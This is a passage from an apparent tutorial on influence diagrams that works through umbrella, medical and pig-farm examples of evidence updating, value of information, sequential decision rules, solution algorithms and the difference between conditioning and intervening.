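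An agent needs to consider how evidence reached it, because a report can carry more information than its literal content. Suppose a flatmate hears the forecast and tells the agent only, "It isn't sunny." If the agent keeps the cloudy and rainy rows of the joint distribution and rescales them, it gets a 0.548 chance of rain, just enough to justify taking the umbrella. But this flatmate always rules out exactly one forecast, and never "rainy". After a cloudy forecast she has to say "not sunny", and after a sunny one "not cloudy". After a rainy one she tosses a coin to choose between the two. A rainy forecast therefore leads to "not sunny" only half the time, so the agent should halve the weight of the rainy rows. The chance of rain is then (0.075 + 0.09) / (0.215 + 0.125) = 0.485, and the agent should leave the umbrella at home.

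The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to show a goat. The contestant's door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, so the other closed door has a 2/3 chance. Conditioning only on the opened door hiding a goat would give each closed door a 1/2 chance. This shortcut works exactly when the report is equally likely under every possibility it leaves open, a condition Grünwald and Halpern discuss in *Updating Probabilities*. "Not sunny" has probability 1 after a cloudy forecast and 1/2 after a rainy one, so it doesn't meet this condition. Replacing the coin toss wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the flatmate always said "not sunny" after a rainy forecast, the shortcut would work for that report but fail for "not cloudy".

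*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) traces such errors to conditioning in too small a space of possibilities, not to conditioning itself. In an influence diagram, the agent can avoid them by adding a chance node for the flatmate's report, with an arrow from Forecast, and conditioning on that node. It then needs the probability of each report given each forecast, which it may not have.

Finally, the tables can go out of date. Suppose the station starts to forecast rain on 30 percent of dry days instead of 10 percent. A rainy forecast now means a 0.46 chance of rain, so leaving the umbrella scores 54 and taking it scores 43. An agent with the old table still calculates a 0.72 chance and takes the umbrella. It can discover the mistake only by comparing its predictions with what happens.

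### Uncertain observations

Suppose the forecast comes over a crackling radio, and the agent thinks it heard "rainy" but isn't sure. It can use *likelihood evidence*, also called virtual evidence, a method Judea Pearl introduced. The agent leaves Forecast unobserved and adds a child node for the sound it heard, which Shachter and Ndilikilikesha (2013) call a "dummy" child in *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making*. The agent knows what sound it heard, so it can condition on the new node as usual.

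For each forecast f, the agent needs the probability λ of hearing that sound if f was the forecast. Suppose this is 0.8 for a rainy forecast and 0.2 for either of the others. Then

P(wet | sound) = Σ λ(f) × P(f, wet) / Σ λ(f) × P(f)

with both sums running over the three forecasts. The result is 0.168 / 0.35 = 0.48. This is below the threshold of 0.533, so the agent leaves the umbrella. Only the ratios between the λ values matter, so 4, 1 and 1 would give the same answer.

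"I am 80 percent sure the forecast was rainy" could instead be a final judgement that already takes into account how common rainy forecasts are. In that case *Jeffrey's rule* applies, which averages the answers for each possibility, weighted by the stated probabilities. The chance of rain is 0.72 after a rainy forecast and 0.16 after one that isn't rainy, so the rule gives 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.608. The agent now takes the umbrella. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, finds a larger gap in a medical example, where a disease affects 1 percent of people and someone is 80 percent sure a test result was positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12 percent chance of disease and Pearl's method gives 3 percent.

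Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, recommend using Jeffrey's rule when the statement gives a probability distribution for the uncertain quantity, and likelihoods when it describes how well each value would explain the evidence. Jeffrey's rule also requires that the source of the uncertainty not change the chance of rain given each forecast. Likelihoods seem the natural choice for the radio, since the crackle affects what the agent hears, not how often the station forecasts rain.

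### Why a decision's results cannot be evidence for it

Suppose the diagram has another chance node, Soaked, which records whether the agent gets soaked. It has arrows from Weather and Umbrella, so it is a descendant of the decision. An information arc from Soaked back to Umbrella would create a loop, and the agent would have to know how its choice turned out before making it. Shachter and Ndilikilikesha say the ban on such arcs prevents the agent from learning anything about a decision it has yet to make.

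Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, allows one exception, for a descendant of the decision that represents a constraint and is fully determined by the decision and the relevant observations. An example would be whether the agent's choice complies with a stadium's ban on umbrellas. But a modeller can express the same constraint without an observation by giving the forbidden choice a prohibitively low utility.

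Breaking the rule can make an agent act on wishful thinking. Suppose an umbrella always prevents a soaking, and after a rainy forecast the agent enters "not soaked" as evidence because it hopes for that result. Without the umbrella, the agent could avoid a soaking only on a dry day, so leaving the umbrella at home appears to score 100. Taking it still scores 56, because the umbrella keeps the agent dry in any weather. The agent would therefore leave the umbrella at home despite a 72 percent chance of rain.

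The agent needs to predict separately for each action whether it will be soaked. The probability is 0.72 if it leaves the umbrella behind and 0 if it takes the umbrella. The agent should use these probabilities to average utility over the outcomes, not as evidence.

Predictions of quantities that the agent can't affect need the same care. If the agent entered its own 0.72 chance of rain into the model as likelihood evidence, the probability would rise to 0.87, and then to 0.94 if it did so again, although the agent had learned nothing. Under Jeffrey's rule the probability would stay at 0.72 because, as Jacobs notes, adjusting a belief to match what one already predicts leaves it unchanged.

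A prediction from another source, such as the weather forecast, can be evidence because it may draw on observations that the agent doesn't have. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses virtual evidence to bring a neural network's predictions into a Bayesian network. A prediction of the agent's own choice raises further problems, which depend on whether that choice counts as evidence.

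The ban applies only to a decision and its own results. The agent can use yesterday's soaking as evidence this morning, and it can check its model afterwards against today's. It can also investigate beforehand how the result would respond to each choice. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) describes a way to redraw the diagram for this purpose, due to Ronald Howard. A new chance node, which is not a descendant of the decision, lists the possible responses, such as "soaked only without the umbrella" and "soaked either way". This node and the choice together determine Soaked. An agent that tests its umbrella for leaks the night before gathers evidence about the new node.

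### What an observation is worth

The forecast raises the agent's best expected utility from 70 to 77, so it is worth 7. An observation's *value of information* is the difference between two maxima, as in the definition that van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use:

value of X = (best expected utility with X observed) − (best expected utility without it)

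All of the forecast's value comes from rainy forecasts, which occur with probability 0.25. Each one changes the agent's choice from an option with expected utility 28 to one with expected utility 56, so the gain is 0.25 × 28 = 7. If the agent could see the weather itself, it would get 100 on dry days and 70 on wet ones, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. Perfect knowledge of the weather is therefore worth 91 − 70 = 21, which is the most that any weather forecast can be worth to this agent.

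If getting the forecast lowered the utility of every outcome by 3, the agent would still gain 4 by getting it. Poh and Horvitz define the forecast's price in money as the payment that would leave the agent indifferent between buying the information and going without it. This payment generally differs from the gain in expected utility unless utility rises in proportion to money.

Information can improve predictions and still be worth nothing. Rain is about four times as likely after a cloudy forecast as after a sunny one, but the agent leaves the umbrella behind in both cases. A forecast that distinguished only "rainy" from "not rainy" would therefore also be worth 7. *Revelation Control* (2026) states that, in general, extra detail has value exactly when no policy based on the coarser information is already optimal. The cautious station and the crackling radio described above are worth nothing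 to this agent because neither can raise the chance of rain above 0.533.

The combined value of several observations can also be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate values, as *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes. Two stations that broadcast the same forecast are worth 7 each and 7 together. Two cautious stations are worth nothing separately, but if their errors are independent, they are worth about 2.5 together, because the chance of rain when both forecast it is 0.63, which is high enough for the agent to take the umbrella.

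These values depend on the agent's utilities. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead look for the largest factor by which information could multiply expected utility under any non-negative utilities. In a problem with this structure, knowing the weather could at most double expected utility, though with the utilities used here the factor is only 91/70 = 1.3. Such a limit helps a designer who must choose what an agent will observe before knowing the agent's goals, but it can be hard to compute. Deciding whether perfect information reaches a given factor is NP-complete even for an agent that forgets nothing, so probably no method is fast on every large problem.

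### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing is never worse on average than choosing at once. In the umbrella table, an agent that ignores the forecast has to take every term from the same column, for a total of 35 or 70. If it uses the forecast, it can take the larger term in each row, so its total is at least 70.

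For the general proof, let g(a, e) = P(e) × EU(a | e), the term that action a contributes when the observation is e. Let a* be the best action without the observation. For every e, the best action given e does at least as well as a*:

maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ g(a*, e)

Adding these inequalities over all possible observations gives

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ Σₑ g(a*, e) = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

The left side is the expected utility of observing first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal only if the same action is best whatever the agent observes.

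Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct for the evidence it uses. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good also applied his result to evidence the agent already has. Consulting one's own records is another observation, so if it takes almost no effort, the theorem supports using all of them.

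The theorem is about averages. Some rainy forecasts come before dry days, and on those days the agent would have done better without the forecast. It also has several conditions:

- The observation costs nothing, and the same actions are still available afterwards.
- Making it changes neither the chances of the relevant states nor the utility of any action in a given state.
- The agent's choice does not affect how likely those states are.
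- The agent has a single, well-behaved probability distribution, and it is certain that it will condition on the result and then maximise expected utility.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) reviews several ways the guarantee can fail. One is that other people may react to the agent's learning. If an umbrella seller raised the price for anyone seen checking the forecast, the agent might do better not to look. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth, 2023) shows that an agent unsure whether it will condition correctly can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. If the umbrella agent expected to mistakenly take the umbrella only when the forecast was cloudy, it would do better to ignore the forecast, because its expected utility would be 64.05 with the forecast and 70 without it.

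In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They prefer the novel for its suspense, but they can first read a free summary that reveals the villain. Reading it would spoil the novel and leave them with the biography, so they reasonably refuse. If a spoiled novel counts as a different option, then the summary has changed the available options, and Good's theorem no longer applies. Schwarz adds that the reader learns both who the villain is and that they now know this, and the second fact ruins the suspense.

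The conditions seem close to true for an agent checking a weather forecast. They are more likely to fail when the agent is choosing among experiences or dealing with people who can see what it has learned.

### Reading usefulness from the graph

A modeller can sometimes tell that an observation is useless before filling in any tables. The test uses *d-separation*, a way of reading independence from a graph. One traces every path from the observation to the utility nodes that the decision can affect, following arrows in either direction. The agent's choice and its other observations count as known. A path is blocked if either of these holds:

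- It passes through a known node at which its two arrows do not both point inward.
- It passes through a node at which both arrows point inward (a *collider*), and neither that node nor any of its descendants is known.

If every path is blocked, the observation is *nonrequisite*, and the agent can ignore it without lowering its expected utility. Testing a variable the agent doesn't yet observe requires first adding an information arc from that variable to the decision.

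In the umbrella diagram, the agent doesn't know the weather, so the path from Forecast through Weather to the utility node is open and the forecast may be useful. If the agent could also see the weather, that path would be blocked. The only other path, through the umbrella decision, is blocked because the decision counts as known, so the forecast would be useless.

Suppose a computer fault at the station can distort the forecast. Learning about the fault is useless to an agent that hasn't heard the forecast, since faults have nothing to do with the weather. Once the agent has heard the forecast, learning about the fault helps it judge how far to trust what it heard. Forecast is a collider on the path from the fault to Weather because both arrows point into it, and observing a collider opens the path.

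Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that, for a single decision, no test based on the graph alone can correctly rule out more observations. An observation that the test rules out is worthless whatever the tables contain. One that it doesn't rule out would have value under some tables, but the actual tables may still make it worthless, as with the cautious station. The test applies only to observations that are not descendants of the decision.

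An agent can also use the graph to rank observations by value. Poh and Horvitz show that if X d-separates Y from the utility node, perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y, provided neither is a descendant of the decision. In the umbrella problem, which follows this order, observing the weather is worth 21, observing the forecast is worth 7, and hearing the crackling broadcast of the forecast is worth nothing.

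Everitt and colleagues use the test to identify which facts a trained system has reason to use. In their example, a university's model predicts applicants' grades. They assume that gender does not affect grades, but that race affects which high school a student attends and the school affects the grade. Under the test, the model has no reason to use gender but may have reason to use the high school. Its predictions could then vary with race even though race is not one of its inputs. Removing the high school from the inputs would prevent this, but could make the predictions less accurate.

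## Several decisions in sequence

Suppose the agent first decides whether to get the forecast, which reduces its utility by c units, and then decides about the umbrella. Poole and Mackworth, on artint.info, call an action taken only to learn something an *information-seeking action*. An agent needs such actions only when it can't already observe everything relevant.

The diagram needs three new nodes. Buy is a decision node with the options yes and no. Price is a utility node with Buy as its only parent, and total utility is now the sum of the two utility nodes. Report is a chance node for what the agent hears, with arrows from Forecast and Buy. It matches the forecast if the agent buys and is "no report" otherwise. The information arcs into Umbrella now come from Buy and Report instead of Forecast. *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2011)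 explains that the extra value is necessary because an influence diagram lists the same observations whatever the agent does, even when, as here, the agent hears a forecast only if it buys one.

A policy now consists of two *decision rules*, one for each decision node. Each rule assigns an action to everything the agent might know at its node. The agent can't evaluate Buy without considering the umbrella rule, because the forecast is worth paying for only if the agent will act on it. An agent that would leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast would get 70 − c by buying and 70 by not buying.

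### Working backwards

The agent therefore settles the last decision first. For each thing it might know by then, it finds the best action, ignoring the price for now.

| What the agent has heard | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | leave | 91.6 |
| cloudy | leave | 65.1 |
| rainy | take | 56 |
| no report | leave | 70 |

If the agent buys, it will hear one of the three forecasts. Weighting the first three rows by the forecasts' probabilities gives 77, as before. Buying is worth 77 − c and not buying is worth 70, so the agent should buy if the price c is below 7, which is the value of the forecast found earlier. At a price of 3, the best policy is to buy the forecast and take the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy, for an expected utility of 74.

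Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy work through a larger problem of this kind in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*. An electricity company can build a conventional reactor, with an expected profit of $7.76 billion, or a riskier advanced one, with an expected profit of $5.50 billion. It can first pay $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components. An excellent result, which has probability 0.6, raises the advanced reactor's expected profit to $10.04 billion. After any other result, the company should build the conventional reactor. The expected profit with testing is therefore 0.6 × 10.04 + 0.4 × 7.76 = $9.13 billion, or $8.13 billion after paying for the test. This is more than the $7.76 billion expected without testing, so the company should test. The test would be worth buying at any price below $1.37 billion.

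The same method works for any number of decisions. Jensen and Nielsen describe it as turning each solved decision into a chance node. Once the agent has found the best umbrella rule, it can write it as a probability table, in which P(take | rainy) is 1 and P(take | sunny) is 0. That leaves a problem with one fewer decision, and the agent repeats the step until it reaches the first decision. When the agent is deciding whether to buy, it predicts its later choice about the umbrella. The prediction is correct only if the agent will follow the umbrella rule.

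### Why the order of the calculation matters

Working backwards alternates between averaging over chance nodes and maximising over decisions. Let d₁, …, dₘ be the decisions in order of time. Let r₀ be everything the agent observes before the first decision, r₁ everything it observes between the first and the second, and so on, with rₘ for whatever it hasn't observed by the last decision. Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, give the general rule, which in the notation used here is

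MEU = Σ(r₀) max(d₁) Σ(r₁) max(d₂) … max(dₘ) Σ(rₘ) P × U

P is the product of the chance nodes' tables, and U is the total utility. The agent works from right to left, starting with the variables it won't see in time for any decision and ending with those it sees first.

Two neighbouring sums can trade places, and so can two neighbouring maxima. A sum and a maximum cannot, because swapping them changes what the agent knows when it acts. The original umbrella problem, with a free forecast, shows the effect:

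| Order of operations | What the agent knows when it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| max(umbrella) Σ(forecast) Σ(weather) | nothing | 70 |
| Σ(forecast) max(umbrella) Σ(weather) | the forecast | 77 |
| Σ(forecast) Σ(weather) max(umbrella) | the forecast and the weather | 91 |

A maximum to the right of a sum can pick a different action for each value of the variable being summed over. An agent that used the last of these orders would expect 91 when it can achieve only 77.

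### Eliminating variables one at a time

Applying the formula directly requires listing every combination of values, and the list soon becomes too long. *Variable elimination* gets the same answer by removing one variable at a time and working with small tables. *9.3 Sequential Decisions*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives a version for influence diagrams. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2007) states the restriction on the order of elimination. If the agent observes a variable before making a decision, it has to eliminate the decision first and then the variable. Otherwise, it has to eliminate the variable first.

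For the umbrella problem with a forecast for sale, the steps are:

1. **Weather.** Multiply the three tables that mention it, P(weather), P(forecast | weather) and the umbrella utilities, and sum over dry and wet. This leaves a table with one number for each forecast and action, such as 14 for taking the umbrella on a rainy forecast and 7 for leaving it.
2. **Forecast.** Multiply by the Report table and sum over the forecasts. If the agent buys, the numbers stay as they were, with one row for each report. If it doesn't, they collapse into a single row for "no report", with 35 for taking the umbrella and 70 for leaving it.
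3. **Umbrella.** In each row, keep the larger number and record the action it belongs to. The rows for a buyer become 49, 14 and 14, and the row for "no report" becomes 70.
4. **Report.** Sum the rows, which gives 77 for buying and 70 for not buying.
5. **Buy.** Subtract the price from 77 and keep the larger number.

The actions recorded in steps 3 and 5 make up the best policy. Bhattacharjya and Shachter store the sequence of sums, products and maxima as a circuit, so an analyst can try different evidence by rerunning the circuit, without planning the elimination again.

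An older approach works on the diagram itself. According to Bielza and colleagues, Olmsted described a method based on arc reversal, and Shachter published the first algorithm for solving influence diagrams. With a free forecast, the analyst first reverses the arrow from Weather to Forecast, as described earlier. Weather's only outgoing arrow now leads to the utility node, so the analyst can average over Weather, leaving a utility that depends on Forecast and Umbrella. The analyst then removes Umbrella by choosing the best action for each forecast, and averages over Forecast to get an expected utility of 77.

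The time and memory that elimination takes depend mainly on the largest table it creates, and the restriction on order can make that table very large. Suppose the agent sees ten yes-or-no signs of rain, such as a falling barometer, each of which depends only on the weather. The agent has to eliminate Weather first, because it doesn't observe the weather before acting. This creates a table of 2,048 numbers, one for each combination of the ten signs and the two actions. Without the restriction, the agent could sum out the signs one by one, and no table would need more than four entries. Liu and Ihler note that this problem can be severe even when the graph is a tree.

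### What no-forgetting demands

The backward method assumes *no-forgetting*, which means that whatever the agent knows at one decision, it still knows at every later one. In the umbrella problem, the agent only has to remember whether it bought the forecast and what it heard. Bhattacharjya and Shachter treat no-forgetting as a requirement for a valid diagram of a single rational individual. Many authors don't draw the arrows that no-forgetting implies. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, draw them all, with arrows into each decision from every earlier decision and everything known at the time.

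No-forgetting becomes very demanding over a long sequence, a problem Jensen and Nielsen call "the curse of knowing that you shall not forget". They give an example with four decisions and two new observations before each. By the last decision the agent knows eleven things, eight observations and three earlier choices. If each has ten possible values, the last decision rule needs an entry for each of 10¹¹ histories. When the agent reaches that decision, it has lived through only one of those histories and can work out the best action for that one alone. But to choose the first action well, it must know how it would act at the end of every possible history.

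An agent can sometimes ignore part of its history when making a decision. Nilsson and Lauritzen identify the observations it can ignore by applying the d-separation test described earlier to each decision in turn, starting from the last. In their example with four decisions, this reduces the largest group of variables that the calculation has to handle together from six to four, without lowering the maximum expected utility.

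No-forgetting is false for some decision problems. Liu and Ihler point out that most systems lack the memory for rules that cover an entire history, and that members of a team often act on different information. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which several agents each read their own imprecise sensor and decide whether to counteract a load that might cause a failure. The agents want the same result, but none knows what the others have read or done. The group behaves like one agent that forgets each reading as soon as it has acted on it.

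### A farmer who keeps no records

In a *limited-memory influence diagram*, the agent making a decision knows only the values of the variables with arcs into that decision's node. Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced the name in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* and illustrated the idea with a fictitious pig farm. A farmer raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and the farmer decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection.

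- The pig has the disease in the first month with probability 0.1.
- A healthy pig is ill the next month with probability 0.2, or 0.1 if treated.
- An ill pig is still ill the next month with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if treated.
- The test is positive for 80 percent of ill pigs and 10 percent of healthy ones.

The farmer keeps no records, so each month's decision can depend only on that month's test and the pig's age. This leaves four rules for each month: never treat, always treat, treat only if the test is positive, or treat only if it is negative. Over three months, that makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies.

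Lauritzen and Nilsson search among strategies by *single policy updating*, where a "policy" is the rule at one decision node. The method starts with any policy at each decision, improves one policy while holding the others fixed, and moves on to the next. It stops when a full round brings no improvement. In their example, they started with a farmer who treats at random and updated the policy for the last month first.

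| Change | Expected income (kroner) |
|---|---|
| start: treat at random every month | 644 |
| month 3: treat if positive | 667 |
| month 2: treat if positive | 690 |
| month 1: never treat | 727 |

A second round changed nothing. Checking the alternatives confirmed that 727 is the highest expected utility among the 64 policies. Never treating gives 669, always treating gives 586, and treating after every positive test gives 718.

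Ignoring a positive test in the first month makes sense because the benefit of an early injection fades. A pig that tests positive in month 1 has a 0.47 chance of being ill, and treating it lowers the chance of illness in month 2 by 0.24. Without further treatment, only 70 percent of that difference carries over to each following month. By the time of the sale, the remaining difference is worth about 83 kroner, which is less than the injection costs.

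A farmer with full records could earn 729 kroner. That farmer would also never treat in month 1, would treat in month 2 only after two positive tests, and would treat in month 3 if that month's test was positive or if both earlier ones were. The records can change the decision about the last injection, which raises the expected sale price by 280 kroner for an ill pig and by 70 for a healthy one. It is therefore worth its cost when the chance of illness is above 1/7, or about 0.143. A pig that tested positive twice, was treated in month 2 and then tested negative still has a 0.16 chance of being ill, so the farmer with records treats it. A farmer following the best policy without records does not treat it, because that farmer sees only the negative test, after which the chance of illness is about 0.085 on average.

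Records are therefore worth only 2 kroner per pig, and many farmers would reasonably not bother to keep them. For longer problems, the full-memory optimum may be impossible to calculate. Lauritzen and Nilsson show how to get an upper bound instead, by solving an easier problem in which the farmer knows more than is realistic. If the farmer could see each pig's true health in the previous month, the best policy would earn 732 kroner. The policy without records therefore earns at most 5 kroner less than the best policy that relies on these tests.

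Jensen and Nielsen suggest using limited memory as an approximation even for an agent that forgets nothing. To choose its first action, the agent assumes that it will later remember only recent events. In their example, remembering only one decision back cuts the rule for the last decision from 100 billion entries to 100,000. At the next decision, the agent uses everything it actually remembers and solves a new approximation from there.

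### When improving one rule at a time stops too early

Single policy updating never lowers expected utility, and it always stops if each update picks a definite action for each observation, because there are finitely many such policies. But it can stop at a policy that can be improved only by changing two rules together. In an example from Liu and Ihler, two decision makers each choose 0 or 1. They get a utility of 1 if both choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. If neither sees the other's choice and both start at 0, switching alone would lower the utility, so updating stops at 0.5. If the second could see the first's choice, the best rule would be to copy it. The first would then choose 1, and they would get a utility of 1.

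A poor starting policy can cause the same problem for a single agent that forgets nothing. Suppose the forecast costs 3 and the umbrella agent starts with the policy "don't buy, and leave the umbrella whatever the report". Because the agent doesn't buy the forecast, it never hears a rainy report, so changing its rule for that case wouldn't raise expected utility, and the search leaves the rule as it is. With that rule in place, buying the forecast would cost 3 and gain nothing. The search therefore stops at an expected utility of 70, although buying the forecast and using it would give 74.

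Starting from random choices solves this problem. If the agent buys half the time, rainy reports do occur, and the update makes the agent take the umbrella after one. Buying then looks worthwhile, and the search reaches 74. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that under no-forgetting, a single round of updates finds the best policy if every action starts with a positive probability and the updates run from the last decision to the first. The same guarantee covers some limited-memory diagrams, which they call *soluble*. In these, the decisions can be settled one at a time, each with a rule that is best whatever rules the remaining decisions use. The pig problem without records isn't soluble, so the method wasn't guaranteed to find the best policy there, though it did.

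For other diagrams, one can run the search from several starting points or update several rules at once. According to Liu and Ihler, the time and memory needed for a joint update grow exponentially with the number of rules updated. Hankimaa and colleagues use a search based on single policy updating to find a good starting policy for an exact solver.

### How large a problem an exact method can solve

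No known method is fast on every influence diagram. Liu and Ihler show that MEU includes, as the special case where the agent observes nothing before it acts, the NP-hard problem of finding the most probable values of some variables after summing over the rest. Maximising expected utility is therefore hard in the worst case even when the agent has no observations to remember. Limited memory adds another difficulty, because a policy can be the best among similar policies without being the best overall.

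Recent exact methods rewrite the diagram as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which general-purpose optimisation software can solve. In such a program, the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For each observation and action, a variable is 1 if the policy takes that action after that observation and 0 otherwise. These methods work without assuming no-forgetting, and the solver can prove that its answer is the best possible.

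An earlier formulation of this kind, Decision Programming, also needs a variable for every complete combination of values. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) published a version that merges combinations that look the same to the agent. In the original umbrella problem, for example, a dry day and a wet day with the same forecast and action would share a variable, which reduces the number of variables from twelve to six.

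Terho and colleagues tested it on a problem about inspecting and maintaining a turbine, with nine chance nodes and two decisions, each with three options. They varied the number of values per chance node from two to six and solved 50 random cases at each size, allowing each case an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows average total times with the solver's default settings. The third method, rooted junction trees, divides the diagram into overlapping groups of variables.

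| Values per chance node | New formulation | Rooted junction trees | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 s | 0.38 s | 6.07 s |
| 3 | 2.64 s | 42 s | out of memory |
| 4 | 49 s | 758 s (10 of 50 solved) | out of memory |
| 5 | 303 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| 6 | 1,111 s | out of memory | out of memory |

With six values per node, the turbine problem has about 90 million complete combinations, and the new formulation needs about 70,000 variables. Changing the solver settings cut the average solution time at this size to 322 seconds. Six values still describe continuous quantities, such as a turbine's condition, only coarsely.

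The other experiment on expected utility modelled an oil prospector who chooses which of several geological tests to commission and then decides whether to drill. With six tests, the new formulation took 10 seconds, compared with 804 for rooted junction trees and 1,878 for Decision Programming. With seven tests, it took 107 seconds, and neither of the other methods finished within the hour. With eight, the new formulation ran out of memory. Each extra test multiplies the number of variables by about eight, so a computer with eight times the memory could probably handle only one more test.

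Rooted junction trees are sometimes a better choice than the new formulation. If the prospector can see the result of each test before commissioning the next, the number of variables for the testing decisions grows exponentially, and Terho and colleagues found that rooted junction trees were more efficient. Junction trees also do well on problems that repeat the same structure over time. In the pig problem, the largest group of variables grows every month if the farmer keeps full records, but stays the same size if the farmer keeps none. Without records, each round of single policy updating therefore takes time roughly proportional to the number of months the farmer keeps the pig.

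## Whether the agent's own action counts as evidence

A neighbour who knows the agent's policy can learn about the weather by watching the agent leave the house. The agent takes the umbrella only after a rainy forecast, so the probability of rain is 0.72 if the neighbour sees the umbrella and 0.16 if not. But if the neighbour handed the agent an umbrella at the door regardless of the forecast, the probability of rain would stay at 0.3.

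The 0.72 is an example of P(x | a), the probability of x after learning that someone did a. The 0.3 is an example of P(x | do(a)), the probability of x when someone sets a from outside. The agent has already heard the forecast, so its own action gives it no further evidence about the weather, and both kinds of probability lead it to the same choice. In other problems they lead to different choices, so we have to decide which to use in the formula for expected utility.

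### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a disease has a severe form and a mild one, each affecting half the patients. Doctors could see which form a patient had, and they mostly treated the severe cases.

| Form | Share of patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The treatment helps both groups. But across all the records, only 58 percent of treated patients recovered, compared with 70 percent of untreated ones, because four in five treated patients had the severe form.

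A doctor now has to decide about a new patient without knowing the severity. Conditioning on the treatment weights each form by how common it was among patients who were in fact treated or untreated:

- Treated: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- Untreated: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

Intervening weights each form by how common it is among all patients, since giving the treatment doesn't change which form a patient has:

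- do(treat): 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- do(don't treat): 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

If recovery is all that matters, conditioning on the records favours withholding the treatment, and intervening favours giving it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, says the two calculations answer different questions. Conditioning compares the people who did one thing with the people who did another, whereas intervening compares what would happen if everyone did the one with what would happen if everyone did the other. Statisticians say that severity *confounds* the comparison in the records because it influences both the treatment and the recovery.

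The formula for intervening comes from the product of tables described earlier. In the records, the joint distribution is P(severity) × P(treatment | severity) × P(recovery | severity, treatment). Setting the treatment from outside removes the middle factor, because severity no longer influences who gets treated. In general, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write it,

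P(all other variables | do(xⱼ = b)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over every i except j

with xⱼ set to b wherever it appears as a parent. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into xⱼ and keeps every arrow out of it.

If the doctor can observe the severity, conditioning and intervening no longer disagree. Under both, a severe patient has a 0.5 chance of recovery with treatment and 0.3 without, and a mild patient has a 0.9 chance with treatment and 0.8 without. This is because the only non-causal path between treatment and recovery runs through severity, and observing severity blocks it.

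An imperfect observation may not be enough. Suppose the doctor has a test that the doctors in the records didn't use, and it identifies the form correctly 90 percent of the time.

| Test result | Conditioning: treated | Conditioning: untreated | Intervening: treat | Intervening: don't treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| mild | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Conditioning now favours treatment after a "severe" result but still narrowly favours withholding it after a "mild" one. Some of the treated patients with a "mild" result had the severe form, which is why their doctors treated them.

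An agent that treats its own action as evidence can avoid this mistake. The doctors in the records could see the severity, but this doctor can't, so this doctor's choice to treat is no reason to think the patient is severely ill. Philosophers call a more general version of this reply the *tickle defence*. If a hidden cause influences an action through the agent's desires or beliefs, and the agent is aware of those, then the action provides no further evidence about the cause. On this view, the correct P(recovery | I treat) is 0.70, and the mistake is to use other people's records as if they described one's own choice. A doctor who did so would withhold a treatment that works and might never discover the error.

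### What makes an influence diagram causal

In the doctor's influence diagram, Treatment is a decision node, so it has no probability table and severity has no influence on it. Conditioning on the decision then gives 0.70 and 0.55 if the rest of the diagram correctly describes what the treatment does. An ordinary influence diagram may not, because its arrows between chance nodes represent probabilistic dependence, which isn't necessarily causal.

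Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, start by asking whether a chance node would have the same value whatever the decision maker chose, which the decision maker can usually answer. If it would, the decision leaves the node unaffected. For example, taking an umbrella leaves Weather and Forecast unaffected, but it can change Soaked. The condition must hold in each possible state of the world, so it is stricter than requiring the node's probabilities to stay the same.

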